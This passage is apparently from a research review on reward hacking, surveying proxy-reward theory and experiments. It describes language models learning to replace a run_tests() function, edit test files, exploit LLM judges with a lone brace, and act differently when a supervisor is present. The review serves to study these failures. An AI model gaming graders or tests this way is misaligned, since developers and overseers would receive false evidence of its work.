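The result for the finite case gives designers little practical reassurance. The proof shows that an unhackable proxy exists by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that had different scores are tied. It gives no reason to expect that anyone would write such a proxy.

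### Why hackable proxies often go unhacked

The hypothetical driving reward from earlier gives 1 point per 100 metres and subtracts 20 for a crash. The trip is 10 kilometres long, and the true scores below are invented.

| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 10 |
| Crash halfway | 30 | 0 |
| Complete the trip | 100 | 100 |

The proxy ranks crashing above staying parked, and the true objective ranks them the other way around, so the proxy is hackable. But an agent that learns to complete the trip gets the highest possible score on both, and its designers would call the reward adequate.

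Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", because their definition also counts disagreements between the proxy and the true reward that training is very unlikely to reach. For example, a dishwashing reward would be hackable if a robot could earn little of it while solving climate change, but nobody expects a robot to find that policy while learning to wash dishes. They suggest that future work should weight each disagreement by the chance that training encounters it.

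In the same 2022 paper, the people who proved the theorem write that designers had so far usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice, with some care. This is close to the optimistic view. They nevertheless advise against treating a learned reward as safe to optimise, and recommend using it to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

The theorem shows that almost every proxy has a flaw somewhere among all possible policies. It doesn't estimate how often the agent can reach such a flaw or how often training exploits it, so nearly all proxies could be hackable even if hacking almost never happens.

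### When strong selection stops helping

A simple statistical model shows how the chance of finding a bad policy changes with optimisation. Suppose a language model writes n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, as in the simplest of Gao and colleagues' experiments. Each proxy score is the response's true quality plus an error unrelated to quality. True quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

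Whether a larger n keeps helping depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. If the error follows the same bell curve as quality, a response's expected quality is exactly half its proxy score. The best of 1,000 responses then has an expected quality of 2.3, and the best of a million has 3.4. Increasing n always raises expected quality in this case, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

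If the error instead has a heavy tail, with a 1/x² chance of exceeding any x above 1, errors above 10 occur once in 100 responses and errors above 1,000 once in a million. Under the bell curve, an error above 5 occurs only about once in 3.5 million responses. With the heavy tail, a response with a high proxy score x has an expected quality of only about 3/x. The expected quality is about 0.08 for the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses and about 0.003 for the highest-scoring of a million. The highest-scoring response is mostly the one with the largest error, so choosing from a handful of responses gives a better result on average than choosing from a million.

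The effect of strong selection depends on how common huge errors are relative to brilliant responses. If the two were equally common, strong selection would keep finding some brilliant responses. If the errors are unrelated to quality, selection can wipe out the gain but can't push the expected quality below the starting average. It could do that only if the errors favoured bad responses.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model may not solve the problem. In the heavy-tailed example, responses with an error above a million have a combined probability of one in a trillion. If the model raised that probability to one in 10,000, its average proxy score would rise by at least 100 while its average quality stayed the same. Its KL divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.002, compared with about 6 for choosing the best of 1,000. Ordinary trial and error would almost never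 find such a response, but a model that could study the grader and work out how to produce one might.

Many natural proxies can't have this problem because their scores have a ceiling. For example, a pass-or-fail test can't score an exploit higher than a correct solution. A reward model's score may have no ceiling. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality eventually fell as selection grew stronger, so the reward model's errors can't have been both bell-shaped and unrelated to quality.

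### A drop in one case out of five

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often optimising a proxy harder lowers the true reward. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They generated small environments, including grids from 2 by 2 to 14 by 14 squares, branching trees, and random networks of up to 512 states. In each one they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies.

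The environments were small enough to calculate policies directly, without training a neural network. For each proxy, the researchers calculated the agent's policy at increasing levels of optimisation, from nearly random to optimal for the proxy. They recorded a drop if the true reward was lower at full optimisation than at some weaker level. About 5,900 of the 30,400 cases (19.3 per cent) had a drop.

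Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops by the angle between the two rewards. A reward in a small environment is a list of numbers, one for each action in each situation. The list defines a direction, just as two numbers do on a map, so any two rewards have an angle between them. Before measuring the angle, they remove the parts of each list that can't affect how the reward ranks policies, so two rewards at 0 degrees rank all policies identically. At 90 degrees the rewards are unrelated, and at 180 degrees they are opposites.

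If the two random rewards have the same length and are at right angles, a proxy containing 10 per cent of the second is 6 degrees from the true reward. An equal blend is 45 degrees away, and a proxy containing 90 per cent of the second is 84 degrees away.

A small example shows how the angle can cause a drop. Suppose a café robot has 12 minutes to work. Serving a customer takes 2 minutes and greeting one takes 1. The owner cares only about customers served, but the proxy gives 1 point for each serving and 1 for each greeting, which puts it at 45 degrees to the true reward. At first the robot has time to spare, so it does more of both, until it serves 4 customers and greets 4. That uses all 12 minutes, so it can raise its score only by replacing a serving with two greetings, which gains a point. If it keeps doing this, it ends up greeting 12 customers and serving none.

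If the proxy gave 3 points for a serving, the angle would be 18 degrees. With all its time in use, the robot would score higher by replacing greetings with servings, and would end up serving 6 customers. The robot's best choice switches at about 27 degrees, where a serving is worth exactly twice as much as a greeting. This threshold is specific to the café example and would change if greeting took longer.

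Real environments have many limits like the robot's 12 minutes. Each time the agent reaches one, it has to change direction, and the new direction may reduce the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues show that these turns tend to become more dangerous as optimisation continues, which explains why drops in the true reward often come late. In further tests, drops were larger when the proxy was further from the true reward and when the agent gave more weight to later rewards. The number of states had no significant effect, which is some reason to think the problem would persist in larger environments.

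The 19.3 per cent figure depends heavily on the mixture of proxies. Suppose that 5 per cent of close proxies and 35 per cent of distant ones cause a drop. The rate would be 20 per cent in a sample with equal numbers of each, but 8 per cent in one where nine proxies in ten were close. A designer who understands the task presumably writes a closer proxy than a random blend, so the experiment's mixture probably raises the rate above the natural one.

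Most of the drops also seem to have been small. In one set of follow-up tests, the average drop across all cases was about 1 per cent of the range between the worst and best achievable true reward, even for far-sighted agents. If a fifth of those cases had a drop, the average among that fifth was about 5 per cent. Some drops were much larger, but designers would hardly notice many of the others.

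A proxy can cause a drop in the true score and still be adequate, or be inadequate without causing one. Suppose the designers require a true score of 70. A proxy that takes the agent from 50 up to 90 and then down to 88 is adequate despite the drop, while one that takes it steadily from 50 to 60 is inadequate. The share of inadequate proxies in this experiment could therefore be higher or lower than 19.3 per cent.

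Karwowski and colleagues also tested a way to prevent drops. If designers can put an upper limit on the angle, the method stops optimising as soon as going further might reduce some true reward within that limit. It prevented every drop in their experiments, but it also stopped many runs that would have kept improving. The average loss of true reward ranged from 10 to 44 per cent, depending on the environment. In the café, with a limit of 18 degrees, the method would stop optimising the 3-point proxy when the robot serves about 5 customers instead of 6.

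The fitted trend suggests that, even when true reward dropped, stopping early was worthwhile only if the drop exceeded about a fifth of the achievable range. For most proxies like these, designers would therefore do better to accept the risk of a drop. Stopping early makes more sense where a large drop would be disastrous.

### Nine proxies built to be wrong

Pan and colleagues used more realistic simulations. They built nine misspecified proxies for four tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, flying the plane in the Atari game Riverraid, and giving insulin to a person with diabetes. They trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward.

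| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Type of flaw | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Weights | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards average speed instead of short journeys | Concept | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes |
| COVID | Gives health too little weight | Weights | No |
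| COVID | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Rewards survival without shooting | Concept | No |
| Diabetes | Measures health risk instead of cost | Concept | Yes |

Five of the nine proxies led to misalignment, which here means that the true reward fell. The type of flaw seems to matter. The true reward fell for one of the four proxies that gave the right goals the wrong weights, three of the four that measured the wrong concept, and the only one whose scope was too narrow.

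With so few proxies, a gap this large between the failure rates for wrong weights and wrong concepts would arise by chance nearly half the time. If the gap is real, how often natural proxies fail depends on which mistakes designers usually make. At Pan and colleagues' rates, 35 per cent of flawed proxies would fail if 80 per cent of the flaws were wrong weights and the rest wrong concepts, and 65 per cent would fail if those proportions were reversed.

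### The car that would not merge

The clearest failure came from the traffic proxy that rewarded average speed. Cars on a slip road had to join a highway, and the agent controlled some of the cars while simulated human drivers controlled the rest. The true objective was to keep journeys short and acceleration low. Average speed seems like a reasonable substitute because fast traffic usually means short journeys.

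Agents with small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and never merged. With 19 cars on the highway and one waiting to join, the average speed is 25 metres per second if the car merges and all 20 travel at that speed. If it stops and the others travel at 30, the average rises to 28.5, but the person in the stopped car never arrives.

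A traffic engineer might well have written this reward in earnest. If they had tested it only with a small network, they would have seen the car merge normally and had little reason to expect the larger network to behave differently.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. In the misaligned cases, larger networks tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of the five cases, all except the diabetes proxy, the true reward fell abruptly at a certain network size, as the agent switched to a different strategy.

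Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so the researchers also made agents more capable in other ways. Letting the traffic agent control acceleration more finely left its proxy reward about the same but lowered its true reward. Giving the COVID agent better information through more testing of the population lowered its true reward slightly. These results support the opponents' claim that greater capability can expose flaws in a proxy reward, at least when a flaw is known to exist.

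Checking whether proxy and true reward rise together can miss such flaws, because agreement on the policies an agent has tried so far is weak evidence about the ones it will try later. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards for policies from early in training and for those with the highest proxy reward. It was positive in nearly every case, including cases where the agent ended up hacking. Only the average-speed proxy for merging had a negative correlation.

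They also tested automatic detectors that compared each new policy with one that people had already approved. Every detector did little better than chance on at least one task.

### How the count changes with the test

The table mainly reflects what happened as networks grew, and it lists the Riverraid proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight as harmless. When Pan and colleagues trained an agent on that proxy for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell. If longer training counts too, six of the nine proxies failed. Counting the other Riverraid proxy would make seven, since some agents trained on it exploited the bug that halts the plane.

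The count could also be lower, because some of the true objectives are debatable. In the diabetes task, larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment. At the prices they use, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the extra insulin cost more than it saved. A doctor who cared mainly about the patient's health would call the same reward adequate.

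The COVID case is also open to question. The agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues judged it worse because strict rules without visible signs of infection may cause unrest. A government willing to accept that risk might prefer this agent. Leaving out the diabetes and COVID cases would reduce the original count to three.

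Many of the trained policies also did not fail. For five of the traffic and COVID proxies, one of the researchers compared each policy's true reward with that of the other policies and labelled it acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. Of the 74 policies with a clear label, 38 (51 per cent) were problematic. This share depends on which network sizes the researchers chose to train, since small networks often behaved acceptably on the same proxies.

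The statistical error is also large. Even if the nine proxies had been a random sample, five failures would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent. They were not a random sample, because the researchers set out to build misspecified rewards of different types. Karwowski and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that most of the proxies led to hacking, which is true of these nine but does not establish the same for proxies in general.

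### One episode in five

Shihab reports a similar-looking figure from ordinary benchmarks. Three experts examined 2,156 training episodes and found reward hacking in 21.3 per cent. The rate was 28.7 per cent in five Atari games and 16.2 per cent in four simulated-movement tasks. The remaining episodes came from three simple grids and three environments built to elicit hacking.

The purpose-built environments may not have raised the overall rate of hacking. The study found the highest rate in Atari, so agents hacked the purpose-built environments no more often than games such as Breakout and Pong. If each environment supplied the same number of annotated episodes, the grid and purpose-built environments together had a rate of about 18.5 per cent, and leaving out the purpose-built ones would raise the overall rate slightly. Environments designed to cause hacking caused surprisingly little of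 it, which suggests that the Atari figure depends on a broad definition of hacking.

The main weakness is how the true objective was defined. Five researchers and practitioners proposed objectives for each environment and discussed them over three rounds until they largely agreed. For Atari, they used measures of completing the game, although Asteroids has no final level. For simulated movement, they used energy efficiency. But the people who designed the movement rewards mainly wanted the body to move forward, so an agent that runs fast and wastes energy may be doing what they wanted.

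The same problem appears in one of the study's simulated applications, where an agent in a competitive game won 89 per cent of its matches but scored only 23 per cent on a measure of gameplay quality. The study treats the gap as a sign of hacking, but the agent succeeded by the standard OpenAI set for its Dota 2 agent, which was to win. The experts who labelled the episodes agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the chosen objectives consistently.

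The study also doesn't explain how the researchers chose the 2,156 episodes from the 15,247. Hacking mostly appeared between the 200th and 800th episodes of training, so a sample with more episodes from that period would have a higher rate. One passage describes 2,156 annotated episodes as free of hacking, which contradicts the 21.3 per cent figure.

The 21.3 per cent figure comes from the paper's first version, dated July 2025. In January 2026 the researchers replaced that version with a revision under a new title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025). Anyone who cites the figure should attribute it to the July version.

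A separate experiment in the July version may be more informative than the headline rate. The researchers varied three features of a reward across 600 training runs in five custom environments. Hacking was 31 per cent lower when the reward was closely aligned with the true objective, and 19 per cent lower when the agent received rewards often instead of rarely. More complicated rewards increased hacking by 9 per cent. The large effect of alignment fits what Karwowski and colleagues found, that closer proxies cause smaller drops.

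### Why the samples differ from natural proxies

The 19.3 and 21.3 per cent figures are similar only by coincidence and can't be combined into a rate of about one in five. Karwowski and colleagues counted drops among pairs of rewards, while Shihab counted episodes of training.

More importantly, none of the experiments drew its proxies from rewards that designers wrote for actual use. The rewards in Karwowski and colleagues' study came from a random-number generator. Designers can avoid many bad proxies by thinking about the task, but they also make systematic mistakes that random generation doesn't reproduce. Participants in Booth and colleagues' food-and-water experiment, for instance, tended to score each condition by how good it seemed at the moment.

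Pan and colleagues built every flaw in on purpose, so their failure rate leaves open how many earnest rewards have one.

Shihab's Atari and movement rewards are natural, since their designers wrote them for real games and benchmarks. But different people supplied the true objectives later, and almost any reward will look like a poor proxy for a goal its designer never had.

Researchers could close part of this gap with little effort. Booth and colleagues already have 30 rewards that people wrote for a known objective, and their grid is small enough for the calculations that Karwowski and colleagues used. Researchers could measure the angle between each reward and the objective to see how close people's proxies usually are. They could then calculate policies at increasing levels of optimisation to see how many of the 30 rewards cause performance on the objective to drop, and how many keep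 it above a fixed standard. The results would apply only to one small task, but they would come from rewards that people had tried to get right.

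## What training experiments with language models say about the rate

If a proxy has a flaw that the agent can exploit, the rate of hacking depends on how often the agent discovers it during training. Several research groups have studied this by training language models on graders with known flaws. The results range from no hacking to models that hack almost all the time.

### Twenty-six exploits

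The result most favourable to the optimists comes from EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wanted to watch hacking emerge but had trouble making it happen. Its testbed has about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, each with a grader that accepts it. The easiest exploits only require the model to put a particular string in a comment. In one of the hardest, the grader passes inputs to the model's code before using them to calculate the expected outputs, so the code can change the inputs to a case it can solve. Each problem description contains a hint, disguised as a specification, log or error message, from which a model could in principle work out the exploit.

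The group trained Alibaba's Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploits and the training settings, and tried both single attempts and second attempts with feedback. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for hacks. In one run, the measure of hacking rose about five times more slowly than the reward. Many of the supposed hacks behind that rise were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that the tests had missed.

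EleutherAI then fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, to imitate 371 examples of 13 exploit types, and tested them on the other 13 types. The two models were about equally able to find exploits, each finding about 35 per cent of them when the prompt asked for exploits. Without such a request, GPT-OSS used exploits more readily, in about 25 per cent of cases compared with under 5 per cent for Qwen.

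These results suggest that a model can train on hundreds of exploitable graders, with hints, and mostly ignore the flaws. But the models were small by commercial standards, and the group had the resources for only limited training. Hacking that grows slowly at first might become common with longer training.

### One exploit for every problem

An experiment with an even smaller Qwen 3 model had nearly the opposite result. To compare ways of preventing hacking, researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming practice. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check the solution, but not that the model could replace that function by defining its own with the same name.

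Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09 per cent of its responses. In every run without a countermeasure, it found the loophole, typically within 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end it hacked 79 per cent of the test problems. In another 14 per cent, it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The researchers planted this flaw, but a developer could easily make the same mistake by loading the tests before running the model's code.

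The two experiments differed in many ways, but the number of exploits may explain much of the contrast. Replacing run_tests() worked on every LeetCode problem, so each success made the same trick more likely on all the others. EleutherAI divided its problems among 26 exploits, or about 29 problems per exploit if split evenly. A model that learned to insert the right comment would gain nothing on a problem with a different flaw. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily carry a habit of hacking from one coding problem to another, but they don't need to when the same exploit works on every problem.

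The timing of hacking can vary greatly even when the model and the flaw stay the same. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on LeetCode problems, using two loopholes and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. It records when at least half of a model's responses first became hacks. Models that hacked more before training did not always reach that point sooner. Repeating a run could shift that point substantially, as could changing the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each or the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model).

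Deng and colleagues used ten runs of the smaller model to build a simulation that tracks the chance that a model will solve, hack or fail each problem. They then predicted when hacking would typically begin under eight new training plans with the larger model. Their median error was 11 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for estimates based on five real runs of each plan. They also nearly doubled the time before hacking took over by using the simulation to reorder the same problems. A grader could therefore seem adequate under one plan and fail under another of the same length.

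### What the model learned beforehand

*Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic game in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, a correct answer is 3 × 5 + 7. The model writes its answer in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both files, so it can cheat by changing the target or making the test accept any answer.

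Only two of the eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to cheat. Qwen2.5-3B ended up cheating about 60 per cent of the time, mostly by changing the target to a number it could reach. The other six improved at the real task, even though the loophole was available throughout.

The researchers then took models that had not learned to cheat, fine-tuned them on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, and repeated the reinforcement learning. About 190 of the solutions (1.2 per cent) were cheats, which nobody had planted. o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't solve a problem, and the usual filter kept those solutions because it keeps any that pass the test. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated almost never at the start of reinforcement learning but learned to within 100 steps, and their rate of cheating exceeded 96 per cent in the final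 evaluation. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on the same solutions and still hardly ever cheated.

Another experiment varied the share of cheats while keeping the number of examples at 2,000. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hacking rate of about 19 per cent when 5 per cent of the examples were cheats, and at around 50 per cent when the share was higher. Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80 per cent at all three shares tested, but got there sooner at higher shares.

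A model can also learn about hacks by reading descriptions of them. In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in the company's production coding environments. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes these environments as vulnerable to particular hacks. MacDiarmid's team also told the model about the hacks in its prompt or trained it on synthetic documents describing them. The study's hacking rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would discover a flaw in a production environment by itself.

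Golechha and colleagues at AISI repeated the study with two Olmo models (7B and 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI) and two GPT-OSS models (20B and 120B). They used programming-contest problems in environments vulnerable to three hacks, and removed any problem that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to use them under most training settings. Olmo 7B was also tested with six prompt wordings and learned to hack under all of them, soonest when asked to hack and latest when asked not to. An instruction that restrains a finished model may therefore only delay hacking during training if the reward keeps reinforcing it.

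In the other version, the models learned about the hacks by training on about 70,000 synthetic news articles, research papers and blog posts, rather than from the prompt. They mentioned the three hacks in 25 to 30 per cent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 per cent for models without this training, but they very rarely used them. Both Olmo models then learned to hack during reinforcement learning, in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

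This makes it hard to label whole model families as likely or unlikely to hack. GPT-OSS was the more likely model to hack after being trained to imitate EleutherAI's exploits, but it did not learn to hack when trained on descriptions of Golechha and colleagues' exploits. Earlier training may explain some of the difference. The Olmo models started from checkpoints that had not yet been trained as assistants, whereas OpenAI had already finished training GPT-OSS.

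### Finding the exploit by chance

An exploit has to turn up by chance before training can spread it. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted-training company Prime Intellect, shows how quickly it can then spread. The company had the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6 per cent of stories before training and in half of them after 18 training steps. "Copper" started at 0.3 per cent and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16 per cent and had reached 48 per cent when training stopped at step 100.

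Prime Intellect concludes that training can find any exploit the model sometimes produces, however rare. That may be true of an unlimited run, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) shows how long a small model could take to find one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with another language model judging whether each answer matched the correct one. Other developers had built these judges in earnest, and most had absurd flaws. One accepted a lone opening brace as a correct answer on 63 per cent of problems.

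A flaw's "exposure" in this study is the number of times per training step that the model can expect a reward for exploiting it:

exposure = N × p × f,

where N is the number of responses per step, p is the share that use the exploit and f is how often the judge accepts it. Suppose a model writes 256 responses, 1 per cent of them are a lone brace and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those. The exposure is then about 1.5 per step.

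Only 19 of the untreated model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 types of exploit the researchers were tracking. Even if the judge had accepted every one, the model would have been rewarded for an exploit about once in 36 steps, or about eight times in a 300-step run. No hacking developed in the runs without added exploits.

To study which flaws a model finds first, the researchers raised p by adding exploits to the fine-tuning examples. In the main experiment, exploits replaced about a quarter of the examples. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive checks. In all 12 of the main runs where this happened, the first flaw exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of those runs.

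Time to exploitation was roughly proportional to 1/exposure, so an exploit with half the exposure took about twice as long. But the time for a given exposure depends on the training settings. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no flaw with an exposure below 1.9 per step took hold. In the LeetCode experiment, a hacking attempt appeared only about once in four steps at the start, and "Tuesday" appeared about once in five, yet both spread in about 100 steps. Those two experiments used learning rates 70 to 100 times as high as Lyu and colleagues did, which may explain much of the difference.

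Blocking an exploit may not delay exploitation much if the judge has other flaws. Lyu and colleagues blocked the exploit that had taken over in each of two runs and restarted the runs from the same point. A different exploit took over each time, only 10 steps later than the original in one run and 20 in the other.

### When honest work pays too little

Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, which the untrained model solved 17 per cent of the time, and not on easy ones, which it solved 76 per cent of the time. The judges, however, accepted exploits equally often on both.

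The training algorithm explains why. Like DeepSeek's, it scores each response against the others to the same problem, here in groups of eight. If the judge accepts only the exploit, the exploit's advantage is about +2.5. If the judge also accepts five honest answers, it is about +0.5. An exploit that the judge accepts 60 per cent of the time therefore scores above average on problems where the judge accepts 20 per cent of all responses, and training would make it more common. Where the judge accepts 65 per cent of all responses, the same exploit scores below average, and training would make it rarer.

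Prime Intellect varied difficulty differently. The model had to write short texts that met a list of requirements, such as having exactly five sentences and no commas. The reward combined a score for meeting the requirements with a secret bonus for using the word "silver".

| Rule for the visible score | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|
| Must meet every requirement | 38 |
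| Only the easiest requirement counts | 47 |
| Must meet any one requirement | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | 77 |

The bonus-earning behavior spread fastest when the visible score was almost always zero. It also spread fairly fast when the model started with a perfect score, because there was nothing else to improve. It spread slowest when honest work could still raise the score steadily, but it took over in all five cases. Prime Intellect doesn't report repeated runs, and Deng and colleagues found that repeats can differ substantially, so the smaller differences in speed may be due to chance.

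Using "silver" was also a mild hack, since a text can include the word and still meet every requirement. The results are better evidence about how fast training spreads a rewarded habit than about how often that habit would make the model fail the task.

Commercial training can involve much harder tasks than Lyu and colleagues' hard problems, since some of Barber and Denain's interviewees accepted success rates of 2 or 3 per cent. Deng and colleagues also found that moving from easy problems to hard ones, a natural order for training, made hacking worse.

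### The boat race as a text game

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds. Each of these small puzzles from 2017 has a reward that the agent receives and a separate, hidden score for what the designers want. In one, based on the CoastRunners problem, the agent earns reward for entering arrow tiles in the right direction around a track, but it can also earn reward by stepping on and off the same arrow. The prompt described the grid and the possible moves but not the goal.

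Models of every size settled on stepping back and forth. The 7B and 14B models earned a visible reward of about 22 and a hidden score near 0, when completing laps could have earned nearly 50. Before training, the models did badly on both measures, with no such gap. Similar failures occurred in other gridworlds even when the algorithm had finer information about which steps had helped, when prompts encouraged exploration, or when the models had a longer memory of past moves.

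However, completing laps could earn slightly more visible reward than the exploit. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training in the game and earned a visible reward of 24. The smaller models had stuck with the first behaviour that earned reward, much like the Atari agents that kept collecting the same bonus. Not telling them the goal probably made this more likely. When Çağatan and Zhao told another 235B model, also untrained in the game, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9 to 22.

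In a second puzzle, the agent can take a shortcut that carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present. Two of three 7B runs reached a visible reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10. In an unfinished run, the 14B model reached a visible reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25, though it still took the forbidden shortcut. Whether its designers would accept this result depends on how much the shortcut matters to them.

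### How often training found the flaw

The experiments that report clear counts can be compared by model or by run.

| Experiment | Help the model had | Learned to hack |
|---|---|---|
| LeetCode with replaceable tests | The name of the test function | Every run |
| *Countdown-Code* | None | 2 of 8 models |
| Golechha and colleagues | Prompt describing the hacks | 4 of 4 models |
| Golechha and colleagues | Documents describing the hacks | 2 of 4 models |
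| Lyu and colleagues, hard problems | None | 0 of 3 runs |
| Lyu and colleagues, hard problems | Exploits among its examples | 12 of 21 runs |
| Lyu and colleagues, easy problems | Exploits among its examples | 0 of 12 runs |

An average of these rows would mean little, because the researchers chose conditions to suit their questions, and most of them wanted hacking to occur. EleutherAI focused on GPT-OSS after Qwen 3 proved slow to hack. Golechha and colleagues tried several styles of hint and based their main results on the one that produced hacking most consistently. This is the opposite of the selection in published environments, which favours successful rewards. A team that wants to see hacking keeps adjusting the experiment until hacking occurs, so the published experiments probably exaggerate how often training finds a given flaw.

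However, most of these models were small and trained for only a few hundred steps. Larger models might hack more, but the evidence on size is mixed. After the contaminated fine-tuning in *Countdown-Code*, the models that hacked most were among the larger ones, whereas Golechha and colleagues' largest model did not learn to hack from documents. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that models bluffed less if they were better at producing answers that a verifier could check. The paper contrasts this with Pan and colleagues' experiments, in which more capable agents exploited the reward more. Both results make sense if capability improves honest work and hacking at different rates.

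### Graders built in earnest

Lyu and colleagues studied judges that are natural graders and found that such a grader can have a glaring flaw that training never exploits. But the untreated model was too small to produce the exploits often, and a stronger model might write them on purpose. A judge's accuracy is also a poor guide to its safety. The judge that was exploited in all three runs on hard problems was more accurate than one that was exploited in only one run, but it accepted a lone brace far more often.

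*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to ordinary practice, because it studies a grader's everyday errors without planting flaws or examples of hacking. The researchers trained a model to answer medical and science questions, with another language model grading each answer against written criteria. One grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a more reliable panel 76 to 82 per cent of the time. During training, GPT-4o-mini's scores rose sharply, while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Using GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed with the panel 92 per cent of the time, reduced the problem but didn't end it. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini still improved somewhat by the panel's standard, so designers might accept the result even though the grader's scores greatly overstated the improvement.

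The first version of the *Gaia2* grader was a clearer failure, since the agent overwhelmed it with complex code. There is no count for either case of similar graders that caused no trouble.

Commercial training runs are long, so a model gets far more chances to find a flaw. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts in training. If it had produced exploits as rarely as Lyu and colleagues' untreated model, it would still have produced about 580. In their main runs, an exploit was rewarded between 234 and 804 times before it took hold. The comparison is rough, since R1-Zero's rule-based grader would have rejected those exploits, and rewards spread over thousands of steps may have less effect than the same number in a few hundred.

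The figure of 580 also assumes that every grader has the flaw. If only 3 per cent did, the figure would be about 17. A flaw in the software that runs all the tests, like those Wang and colleagues found in popular benchmarks, is therefore much more likely to dominate a training run than a weak test in a single problem.
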